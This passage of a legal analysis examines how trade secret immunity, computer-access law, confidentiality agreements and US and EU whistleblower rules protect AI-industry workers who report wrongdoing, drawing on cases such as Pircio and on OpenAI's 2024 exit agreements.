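An employee first won under the immunity in *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), according to Mintz's *District Court Grants Protection under DTSA Whistleblower Immunity for First Time* (2018). The drug company Lannett had fired Wendy Christian in January 2015, and she sued it for sex and disability discrimination. During the case she produced more than 22,000 pages of company documents, and Lannett responded with a trade secret claim, which a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed.

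The ruling is less helpful to whistleblowers than its length suggests. Trading Secrets (2018) points out that Christian had kept the documents before the DTSA existed. The disclosures after it took effect were to her own lawyer and then to Lannett's side in the lawsuit, so they were very unlikely to have given the secrets to a rival.

*FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), a decision by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, is much more useful for AI workers. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a firm that tested the computer controls of the energy company FirstEnergy. In July 2020, prosecutors charged the speaker of Ohio's House in a scandal involving a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. According to the two companies, Pircio downloaded 57 confidential FirstEnergy files after Clearsulting had fired him, including some unrelated to his work. He gave the files to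 a lawyer, who gave them to the SEC.

Judge Philip Calabrese dismissed the trade secret claims before either side had gathered evidence. The companies argued that they might later discover another purpose, but he called this speculation. They also argued that the immunity covers disclosing a secret but not acquiring it. He replied that this would be nonsensical, because a worker could safely give a lawyer a file but not obtain it.

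Pircio won early largely because of a letter his lawyer had sent Clearsulting, which said that Pircio had shared the documents only with the lawyer and, through him, government officials. The judge could rely on the letter because the companies had attached it to their own complaint. A more careful employer would leave such a letter out. IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* (2020) advises companies to sue first because their complaint then limits what the judge can consider on a motion to dismiss.

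Several other workers have failed to end a case early, or have won only part of what they wanted:

| Case | What happened to the documents | How the court ruled on the immunity |
|---|---|---|
| *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018) | An employee used company information in complaints to a state agency, and sent dozens of documents to her own email | Too early to decide, because the complaints might not have been confidential |
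| *Argos v. Young* (2019) | A concrete company's employee secretly copied files and gave some to a lawyer for a price-fixing suit | Too early to decide, because many files allegedly had nothing to do with that suit |
| *Sorensen v. Polukoff* (2020) | Information about possible health care fraud went to a lawyer and the Justice Department, but there were also allegations that the recipient's side used it to compete | Covered the reports, but not the alleged business use |
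| *Garcia v. Vertical Screen* (2020) | An employee sent confidential documents to his own email | Too early to decide, because it was unclear whether a lawyer had received them |

*Argos* is the most worrying of these cases for whistleblowers. The company had reason to suspect Young, because he joined a competitor shortly after it dismissed him, but it waited two years to sue. Berman Fink Van Horn's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update* (2020) calls the ruling sound on the facts available, but warns that the immunity would lose much of its value if an employer could overcome it merely by alleging that some of the documents were irrelevant.

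These decisions all come from trial courts, whose rulings do not bind other judges, and no federal appeals court appears to have settled how early in a lawsuit a worker can rely on the immunity. A worker who gives documents only to a lawyer or an agency has a good chance of winning in the end, but she may face a year or two of litigation first.

### Taking documents in bulk

A lawyer can help reduce that risk by deciding which documents a worker needs before she copies anything. Courts have been much less sympathetic to people who take everything and decide later which documents they need.

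In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), an employee argued that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act entitled him to keep confidential files despite his agreement with the company. The judge held that the act did not allow him to break the agreement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, took a similar view in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011). After learning that her job was ending, Mary Cafasso had copied almost 11 gigabytes of data for a fraud suit. The court upheld a judgment against her for breach of contract. It did not rule out protection for whistleblowers who take documents, but said they would need to show why each kind of document was reasonably necessary to their claim.

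Both cases predate the DTSA and concerned contracts, so they do not decide how far the immunity reaches. They still show how a judge is likely to view an employee who downloads a whole research drive. The law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer describes the earlier cases as balancing a whistleblower's need for evidence against a company's need for secrecy.

Menell reasonably objects to making ordinary workers prove that every page was relevant, because an engineer who doesn't know whether the scraping was unlawful can't be sure which logs prove it. But a report of wrongdoing is unlikely to require some files that AI companies hold, such as a complete set of model weights. The résumé firm's scraped collection also contains the addresses and job histories of people who have nothing to do with the dispute. If the engineer took the whole collection, the firm could argue that she had a purpose other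 than reporting, and the applicants might have their own complaints.

A worker who fears that her employer will delete evidence could copy the few files that matter most and give them straight to a lawyer, who can demand that the company preserve the rest. She could also tell an agency where the files are. Both approaches are slower than copying the whole drive, and occasionally the evidence will disappear in the meantime.

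### Computer access after Van Buren

The immunity does not cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That act applies to people who get into a computer without permission or "exceed[] authorized access". Until 2021, courts disagreed about whether an employee who was allowed to open a file exceeded her access by opening it for a purpose her employer had forbidden.

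In Pircio's case, Judge Calabrese followed appeals court precedent that read the act narrowly, as a law against hacking. Clearsulting had conceded that Pircio was not a hacker, and the claim failed. Three months later the Supreme Court adopted a narrow reading nationwide in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The court held 6–3 that he had not broken the act, because he was entitled to use the database even though his purpose was corrupt. Under that ruling, a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them.

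This helps whistleblowers a great deal. If the engineer's own login opens the folder with the bias test, opening it to prepare a report isn't hacking. She would risk a hacking claim if she borrowed a colleague's password or got around a block on the folder.

In *Van Buren*, the court did not decide whether a file is off limits only when a technical barrier protects it, or also when a written policy forbids access. If an AI company lets all its researchers open a folder of dangerous evaluation results, but its handbook restricts the folder to one team, it is unclear whether an employee from another team who looks inside exceeds her access. Someone who keeps using an account after her dismissal is at greater risk, because the company can argue that she no longer has any permission. Pircio's victory should not reassure her much, because Clearsulting had conceded the point about hacking.

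State laws can also be stricter. California's computer crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, can apply to someone who logs in with a valid password and then copies data without permission. Pircio faced a claim under Ohio's computer law. Judge Calabrese declined to decide it once the federal claims were gone, so the companies could still pursue it in state court.

### Where the immunity runs out

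For safety researchers, the most important limit is that the disclosure must concern a suspected "violation of law". A tester who believes that a model could escape during a test may have no violation to report. If the danger is lawful and she gives the Attorney General the model's design, the immunity does not protect her, however serious her evidence and however carefully the office handles it. She can meet the requirement if she reasonably suspects that the company is ignoring its published safety framework, which would violate SB 53. If she has no violation to report, she should describe the danger without revealing the design.

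She also has no immunity for sending the design to a journalist or a safety group such as METR. It is less clear whether immunity covers disclosure to an expert her lawyer hires. The lawyer can make the expert promise secrecy and may need the expert's advice to investigate a violation, but the clause mentions only officials and lawyers. It is safer for the lawyer to consult the expert without revealing the secret.

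Mixed motives are probably less of a danger than the word "solely" suggests. The companies argued that Pircio's motives might not be pure, but Judge Calabrese thought this made no difference as long as Pircio had not disclosed the files more widely. On that view, an engineer who dislikes her manager, or hopes for a reward from the SEC, can still have reporting as her only purpose. She would risk losing immunity if she also used the files to get a job at a competitor, or threatened to release them unless the firm paid her more.

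An employer can also sue for breach of contract, which is not a claim under trade secret law. Menell had hoped his proposal would assure workers that they could consult a lawyer without violating a nondisclosure agreement, but the clause Congress enacted does not mention contract claims. Judge Calabrese still held that Clearsulting could not use a contract claim to punish Pircio for immune disclosures, partly because Pircio's employment agreement included the immunity. That argument is weaker for a worker whose agreement omits the immunity, so an employer may benefit from ignoring its duty to give notice.

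The immunity also does not excuse the worker's own part in the wrongdoing. An engineer who helped to collect unlawful data can show a prosecutor the logs without committing a trade secret offence, but the prosecutor could still charge her over the collection. In March 2024 the US Attorney's office for Northern California, which covers Silicon Valley, announced a whistleblower pilot programme that lets prosecutors agree not to charge some participants who come forward with information about a crime. WilmerHale's *2024 Trade Secret Update* (2024) discusses the programme alongside the immunity.

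Finally, an employer can dismiss someone for an immune disclosure unless another law forbids it. The clause on retaliation suits lets a worker use trade secrets as evidence, but her right to sue has to come from another law. This split is hard for a layperson to follow. Theranos, a blood-testing company, used nondisclosure agreements to hide the failure of its technology. *Secrets, Lies, and Lessons from the Theranos Scandal* (2021) found that whistleblowers' protections, including trade secret statutes, were "neither readily accessible nor certain".

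### Trade secrets in the AI laws

Neither the AI Whistleblower Protection Act nor SB 53 appears to add its own immunity for AI workers who disclose trade secrets. Such an immunity could have covered disclosures about dangers that break no law, which the existing immunity does not cover.

The federal bill would forbid an employer to retaliate when a worker reports a poorly handled danger to public safety, even if the danger is lawful. If it is lawful, the DTSA's immunity would not cover trade secrets in the report, so a company that could not fire the worker might still sue her for the disclosure. She could argue that the lawsuit is retaliation, but she would already be paying lawyers to defend her. Congress could avoid this conflict by extending the immunity in section 1833(b) to reports of "a substantial and specific danger", with the same requirement of confidentiality. Trade secret owners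 would lose very little, since the same officials would receive the secrets under the same duties.

SB 53 has a similar gap because it does not expressly block trade secret suits. It protects safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, and it bars contracts that would prevent such reports. The DTSA does cover reports of SB 53 breaches, because these violate state law.

Most of SB 53's references to trade secrets concern what the public may see. A developer can redact its published safety framework to protect a trade secret, but it must describe what kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. An employee who suspects the company of abusing this power can therefore tell the Attorney General that a full version exists, without taking a copy. The Attorney General must also leave trade secrets out of yearly summaries of workers'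 reports.

California's general whistleblower law, however, does not protect workers who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets (section 1102.5). A worker could reply that a disclosure that federal law allows is not a violation. That seems the better reading, because otherwise a company could fire people for using a channel that Congress created for them. But a worker who can make her report without the secret would be unwise to depend on this argument.

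### The engineer's lawyer, agency and reporter

Suppose the engineer works in California and has the full bias report, which she opened with her own login. The report explains a new way of measuring unfairness, so part of it is probably a trade secret.

She takes it to an employment lawyer and asks whether the firm is breaking discrimination law. The immunity covers this disclosure more clearly than any other. She should tell the lawyer in writing that the report is confidential and that she wants advice on a suspected violation, because a short note could later help her as the lawyer's letter helped Pircio. If the firm finds out and fires her, section 1102.5 may help even though lawyers are not on its list of recipients, since it also applies when an employer believes a worker may be about to report.

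The lawyer then sends the report to California's Civil Rights Department, which enforces the state's rules on automated hiring. The immunity covers this too, because the engineer is indirectly disclosing the report to a state official. It would also cover a report to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The commission is unlikely to investigate, but the immunity doesn't depend on the official acting.

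If the scraping logs show only a breach of the website's terms, the firm could argue that the immunity doesn't apply to them. Her lawyer should send them only if there is a real suspicion of something more, such as copyright infringement or a bypassed login, and should name that suspicion in the covering letter.

Three months later she has heard nothing from the department and sends the same report to a newspaper. She has no immunity for this disclosure, so the firm can sue her over the measuring method, and it may use the article as evidence that she wanted publicity from the start. *Sorensen* suggests that she would keep her immunity for the earlier disclosures, because the court separated the confidential reports from what allegedly happened to the information afterwards. If she had told the reporter only that 30% of women and 42% of equally qualified men passed, the firm would probably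 have had no trade secret to sue over and would have had to rely on the confidentiality agreement she signed when hired.

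## Confidentiality agreements, equity and forced arbitration

The résumé firm may be able to sue the engineer for breach of contract even if she reveals no trade secret. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders's commentary on the 2024 open letter he signed, defines confidential information as anything nonpublic about the company, including internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give it no advantage over rivals. Most whistleblowers' evidence is confidential under this broader definition.

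### How a contract can silence a worker

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a worker from revealing confidential information. Most technology workers sign one when they are hired, and it usually still applies after they leave.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if it is true and based on public facts. Suppose the engineer resigns and writes online that she wouldn't trust the firm's model with her own job application. This doesn't break her NDA, because it reveals nothing confidential, but it does break any non-disparagement clause she signed.

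A company can back either promise with a threat to the worker's equity, meaning shares or similar units. Even after equity "vests", meaning the worker has earned it, she often can't sell it at a private company until the company arranges a sale. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which median pay for Anthropic's engineers was about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. A company normally has to sue to get damages for a breach, but if it can cancel the worker's equity instead, she has to sue to get it back.

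Some contracts also require a worker to notify the company, or get its consent, before she speaks to a government agency. She then can't report anonymously, and her employer has time to prepare its defence or find a reason to dismiss her.

A mandatory arbitration clause sends a whistleblower's dispute with her employer to a private arbitrator instead of a court, usually with no jury, no public file and very limited rights of appeal. The clause doesn't restrict what she may report, but if she wins a retaliation claim, her colleagues may never hear about it.

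### OpenAI's exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, worried that the company wasn't prioritising safety enough. OpenAI's exit papers included a lifelong ban on criticising the company. According to the Vox reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Employees who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned.

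Kokotajlo refused. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), he wrote on the online forum LessWrong in May that the equity was worth about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He also explained that he still owed OpenAI the confidentiality he had promised when he joined, so refusing left him free to criticise the company but not to reveal its confidential information.

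Vox described the agreements on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the provision and said he hadn't known about it. Within days Vox obtained company documents. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that they carried the signatures of Altman and other executives and allowed OpenAI to use equity as leverage over former employees.

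The signatures don't prove that Altman lied, because a busy executive can sign a document without reading every clause. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused him in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov was working for Anthropic, a competitor, by then, but his time at OpenAI put him in a better position than most to judge.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from those papers and released past employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual clause also stops the company from criticising the employee.

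It is hard to tell how many people this freed. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, but knows of only five who have publicly confirmed their release. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* suggests the company may not have written to everyone. Because the agreement barred signers from revealing that it existed, a former employee who stays silent may still be bound by it or may have nothing to say.

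OpenAI backed down because of bad publicity, and no court decided whether the clauses were valid. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law allowing OpenAI to propose such terms did not change, so another company could propose them too.

### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

Kokotajlo helped organise the Right to Warn letter, which appeared on 4 June. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the signatories without charge. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked AI companies to commit to four things:

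1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let current and former employees raise such concerns openly, including with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
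4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The first request dealt directly with OpenAI's exit agreement. The fourth was a much larger demand because it would override an ordinary NDA. The signatories accepted that workers should still avoid revealing confidential details unnecessarily. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed. Google did not answer journalists' requests for comment.

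The letter could only ask. OpenAI whistleblowers who complained to the SEC wanted the regulator to act, and in a letter dated 1 July they urged its chair to investigate. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements did the following:

- banned disparagement without an exception for reports to the SEC;
- required the company's consent before employees gave confidential information to federal authorities;
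- made employees keep the agreements themselves secret;
- made employees give up rewards for whistleblowing.

OpenAI denied ever trying to stop disclosures to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. In a letter to Altman, Grassley (2024) asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had allowed it. A complete answer would have helped test the denial. AIWI found no public record of SEC action on the complaint.

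### What company policies promise

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows staff to report to a government body without telling the company first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate for good-faith reports. The policy covers contractors and interns as well as employees, and it includes safety concerns that involve no violation of law, such as biased outputs or weak safeguards. Its coverage is broader than SB 53's and would include both the tester's warning and a report like the engineer's.

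The policy's "outside authorities" are government bodies, so they don't include journalists or safety research groups. The policy also classes unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, along with using unapproved communication channels and taking documents out of the company's systems "unless protected by law". These rules give OpenAI broad grounds for dismissals like those of October 2026.

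OpenAI also handles safety concerns less formally than suspected misconduct. Its compliance team consults experts and may conclude that the right people have already made the decision. This is sensible for an honest disagreement about risk, but it doesn't help much if the concern is about those people. The policy allows the team to take a concern to the board's safety committee.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies. But AIWI has warned that OpenAI's promises against retaliation may be voluntary, in which case a dismissed worker might be unable to enforce them in court.

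Anthropic's standard severance agreements included non-disparagement terms until mid-2024, when the company began removing them. A co-founder said it would not enforce the old ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous models. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes how limited the published policy is. It would tell someone with evidence of unlicensed training data little. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic had described a wider policy in a survey the month before but had not published it.

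The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, scores companies on whether they state clearly that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. AIWI reports that Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google each scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored 0. A zero means that the company has published no such statement, but it doesn't show that the company's contracts gag anyone. In the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), no company scored above 7 for its protections against retaliation.

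### Terms that courts and regulators reject

The clearest federal limit on these contracts is SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to "impede" a person from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). This includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to enforce one. Because the prohibition is worded as "no person" may do this, it covers private AI developers as well as listed companies. The rule exempts some information that lawyers hold about their clients.

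In May 2026 the SEC used the rule against Foot Locker, a shoe retailer. About 148 departing employees had signed severance agreements that required them to give up any SEC whistleblower award, according to a case summary by NYU Law. The SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026) acknowledges that the regulator knew of nobody who had stayed silent because of the clause, and of no attempt to enforce it. Foot Locker had begun removing the clause before the SEC contacted the company. It had still broken the rule, because the clause took away a financial reason to report.

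Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) notes that the order was the first such case under the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, so the policy has survived a change of administration. But the penalty was only $148,000, or about $1,000 per agreement, which a leading AI company would hardly notice. The rule also covers only reports to the SEC about securities law, so it would protect a tester who says that executives lied to investors about a failed evaluation, but not one who tells the Attorney General that the next evaluation is dangerous.

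Outside securities law, a worker may have to rely on the public policy doctrine, which lets courts refuse to enforce a contract term when the harm to the public clearly outweighs the reasons for enforcing it. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), a federal appeals court applied the doctrine to stop a drug company from enforcing settlement terms that barred employees from helping the EEOC investigate sexual harassment. The doctrine is much less predictable when a worker speaks to someone other than an enforcement agency.

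California's rules are firmer. Section 1102.5 bars employers from adopting policies that prevent employees from reporting violations to the government. The Institute for Law & AI worried that similar wording in a draft of SB 53 would not cover individual contracts, but the final act expressly prohibits frontier developers from using contracts to stop their safety staff from making reports protected by SB 53 or section 1102.5.

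A separate California law, in force since 2022, protects more than reports to officials. It bars employers from requiring workers to sign non-disparagement or similar agreements that deny them the right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace, including discrimination. Employers can still protect trade secrets, as well as confidential information that doesn't involve such acts.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would prevent employers from using any agreement to waive the rights it creates, and would make arbitration clauses signed before a dispute unenforceable against claims under the act. Sarbanes-Oxley already has both rules, but Title VII and section 1102.5 claims usually go to arbitration if the worker has agreed to it. States can do little about this, because federal law favours arbitration. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that would have stopped employers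 from making arbitration a condition of employment. A tester who has signed an arbitration clause could therefore have to take a retaliation claim under SB 53 to a private arbitrator, even though she could take a claim under the federal bill to court.

An arbitration clause doesn't bind the government. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed the EEOC to sue for a worker who had agreed to arbitrate his own claims.

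### Why an unenforceable clause still works

Suppose a departing researcher has $2 million in vested equity, and a lawyer tells her there is a 90% chance a court would strike down the clause that threatens it. Speaking out would still carry an expected loss of $200,000, before legal fees. Few people would take that risk with most of their family's savings, and lawyers can rarely be so confident. The company risks much less, because if it loses, it usually only has to pay what it already owed. In the meantime, the clause may have silenced hundreds of others who never asked a lawyer.

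Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a ban on impeding reports to the federal bill, modelled on Rule 21F-17. It would cover agreements that a worker could reasonably understand as forbidding a protected report. The bill's existing ban on waivers would help a worker who has already reported and must defend herself, but a company could still keep a sweeping NDA in its hiring papers, knowing that it was partly void, and break no rule until it used the NDA against someone. The omission of a general ban on impeding reports is odd, since the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* presents the bill partly as a response to the chilling effect of such agreements.

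They also want the bill to mention equity. The bill offers double back pay, but courts have not settled whether that includes unvested equity. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California court held that stock options were not wages. If an engineer who earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, lost a year's pay and a court doubled only her salary, she would get $557,000, the same amount she had lost. If the court counted the equity too, she would get about $1.1 million.

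Nor does the bill expressly protect someone who helps a colleague prepare a report, or who refuses an order she reasonably believes is illegal.

### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to use NDAs. Trade secret law doesn't cover everything a company may reasonably keep private, such as an employee's medical leave or an unfinished plan that might never be worth anything. A clear agreement also tells staff what they must protect before they make a mistake. Confidentiality matters in AI because foreign governments want the technology and researchers often move between rivals. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these laws could expose trade secrets.

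Confidentiality can also help safety work. A researcher is more likely to write "I think this model is deceiving us" in an internal memo if she doesn't expect the press to publish it. If staff stop writing down their doubts, managers get fewer warnings, and a future whistleblower has less evidence.

These arguments support an NDA with a clear exception for lawyers and government agencies. They don't justify making workers ask permission to contact a regulator, because a regulator can keep a secret. They also don't justify a lifelong ban on criticism based on public facts, because such criticism reveals nothing to a competitor. A non-disparagement clause can be fair when both sides have lawyers and agree to it as part of settling a dispute. OpenAI instead attached its clause to equity that people had already earned, so they got nothing new in return for their silence.

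### What the engineer's agreement can forbid

Suppose the engineer works in California for a privately held firm. When she joined, she signed a broad NDA, a non-disparagement clause, an arbitration clause, and a clause requiring her to notify the firm before speaking to any agency.

| What she wants to do | Whether the agreement can stop her |
|---|---|
| Ask her own lawyer whether the bias is illegal | Almost certainly not |
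| Report the bias test to the EEOC or the state's Civil Rights Department | No, and she need not notify the firm first |
| Tell the SEC that the firm lied to its investors about the data | No, and she need not notify the firm first |
| Tell the FTC about the false sales claim | Almost certainly not |
| Tell a newspaper the two pass rates | Uncertain |
| Tell a newspaper that the firm ignored a website's terms | Probably |
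| Give a newspaper the source code or the new method of measuring bias | Yes |
| Take a section 1102.5 retaliation claim to court | Probably, by sending it to arbitration |

The pass rates are the difficult item. She could argue that they show unlawful discrimination, which California's 2022 law allows her to disclose. The firm could reply that the law covers only discrimination in its own workplace, and that any discrimination here happened in its customers' workplaces. Her argument seems stronger if the firm also uses the model to hire its own staff. Even if she is right about the contract, section 1102.5 doesn't protect a report to the press, so the firm might be unable to sue her for speaking but still able to fire her.

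An employee has the most room to negotiate when she leaves, because the firm then wants her to sign a new agreement. California gives a departing employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer about an agreement that restricts what she may disclose. She can use that time to check whether the firm is offering anything she hasn't already earned, and to ask it to delete the non-disparagement clause or add an exception for what she has found.

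## European rules on reporting and on trade secrets

Several clauses in the engineer's agreement would be much weaker if her firm were in the European Union. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, prevents any contract or arbitration clause from taking away a worker's right to make a protected report. A worker who reports under the Directive's rules does not breach her NDA, and member states must penalise anyone who tries to stop her from reporting.

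A directive requires member states to achieve a result through their own laws, so an engineer in Germany would sue under German law. The Whistleblower Directive sets minimum protections for workers, and countries can add more.

### Many kinds of worker, but only some kinds of breach

The Directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, people who work for suppliers, job applicants and former workers. A data labeller at an outside supplier would qualify. An unpaid evaluator probably would too, though the proposed US federal bill might not cover them. The Directive also protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives if the company could punish them at work for the whistleblower's report.

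The rules on what a worker can report are narrower. Her report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the fields the Directive lists. The fields most relevant to AI are product safety, consumer protection, the security of computer networks, and privacy and personal data.

Discrimination at work is not among the subjects listed in the EU Whistleblower Directive, so the Directive does not cover a report just because it shows discrimination. EU equality law forbids sex discrimination in hiring and separately forbids punishing employees who complain about it. In the United States, by contrast, discrimination in hiring is one of the easier subjects to report.

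Within the listed fields, "breach" includes conduct that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. A worker can also report a breach that is "very likely to occur", or an attempt to hide a breach.

A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the EU Whistleblower Directive covers it, so she is still protected if she makes a reasonable mistake about either. According to the preamble, her motives are irrelevant, but the Directive does not protect people who pass on unsubstantiated rumours.

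### When a worker can go to an authority or the press

Employers with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel. Whoever runs it has seven days to acknowledge a report and then three months to explain what the company has done or plans to do about it. Member states must encourage workers to try this channel first where it is likely to work, but workers can go straight to an authority. Workers who report only to their employer are still protected, unlike Paul Somers, who did the same and was not protected under the Dodd-Frank Act.

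Each country chooses the authorities that receive reports. They normally have three months to respond, or six in complicated cases. An authority that cannot deal with a report must forward it to one that can. A report to an EU body counts the same as a report to one of these authorities.

A worker can go public if she has reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action in time. She can go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe one of the following:

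- the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest;
- she would risk retaliation by reporting to an authority;
- an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because the company may destroy the evidence.

An authority's response can be appropriate even if it disappoints the whistleblower. According to the preamble, an authority may properly decide that a breach is clearly minor and close the case.

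The preamble also treats telling elected officials or civil society organisations as public disclosure. A researcher who gave evidence to a safety group such as METR would therefore have to meet the same conditions as one who called a newspaper. European law would probably not have helped the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 if their only disclosures were to outside safety groups.

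### The employer has to explain the dismissal

Under the Directive, a worker who claims retaliation has to prove that she made a protected report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the employer harmed her because of the report, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". Trevor Murray, who lost his award against UBS in a dispute over the connection between his report and the harm, would not have had to prove that connection under the Directive.

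The outcome is less clear when an employer has mixed reasons. If the résumé firm fires the engineer partly for her report and partly for missed deadlines, it might argue that the deadlines were a justified ground. But under the preamble, an employer should have to show that its action was not linked to the report "in any way", which the firm could not do. The preamble is not binding by itself, so national courts may decide such cases differently.

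The Directive also requires full compensation and access to temporary relief while a case continues. It forbids dismissal, threats, bad references and blacklisting.

### Article 87 of the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI had entered into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change to the text, shows that the amendments did not change Article 87 or its starting date. However, they postponed many of the duties whose breach a worker might want to report.

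| Duties under the AI Act | When they apply |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | Already in force |
| Older general-purpose models | From 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, including hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

Before August 2026, workers had to find another EU law that covered their report. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports the European Commission's view that the Directive did not automatically protect reports about the AI Act, but could protect some that also concerned product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the Directive had covered the AI Act all along because the Act is itself a product safety law. That argument was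 optimistic, because the Directive defines product safety through lists of specific laws, which do not appear to include the AI Act. Article 87 would also have been largely unnecessary if the Directive had already covered the Act.

These older routes still matter because of the postponements. A worker who finds that a diagnostic model was trained on patients' records without permission can already report this as a breach of data protection law, regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

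### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025. It is for people with a professional connection to the developers of these models or of other AI systems the office supervises. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that they can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to Pingen, the office should tell them within 14 working days whether it can handle the case.

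AIWI, which gave the office some advice on the tool's policies, says that three staff members receive all the reports and need a whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI considers the design strong but says it cannot verify how well the protections work in practice. The Commission does not appear to have published figures on how many people have used the tool or what their reports achieved.

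The office can now do more with a report than it could when the tool opened. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. An employee's report could help it decide which documents to request. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

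The Hugging Face breach showed why the AI Office needs reports from insiders. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese news service Yicai). If the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives had also told the AI Office, it might have asked questions before the damage was done.

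### Trade secrets in a protected report

Article 21(7) of the Whistleblower Directive treats disclosing a trade secret as lawful if the worker meets the Directive's other conditions and has reasonable grounds to believe that this is necessary to reveal the breach. If her employer sues, she can rely on her report to ask the court to dismiss the case. Under the preamble, the employer must prove that she did not meet the conditions. In *Unum v. Loftus*, by contrast, an American judge put the burden of proof on the worker.

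The Directive also gives workers more freedom in how they gather evidence. Its preamble protects people who copy documents they may lawfully see, or take them off the premises, even if their contract forbids it. It also gives immunity from civil liability to someone who reads a co-worker's emails, unless the access was a crime. A worker who hacks into an account can still be prosecuted. Workers are also not protected for disclosing extra material that they had no good reason to think necessary, such as a complete set of model weights attached to a complaint about one dataset.

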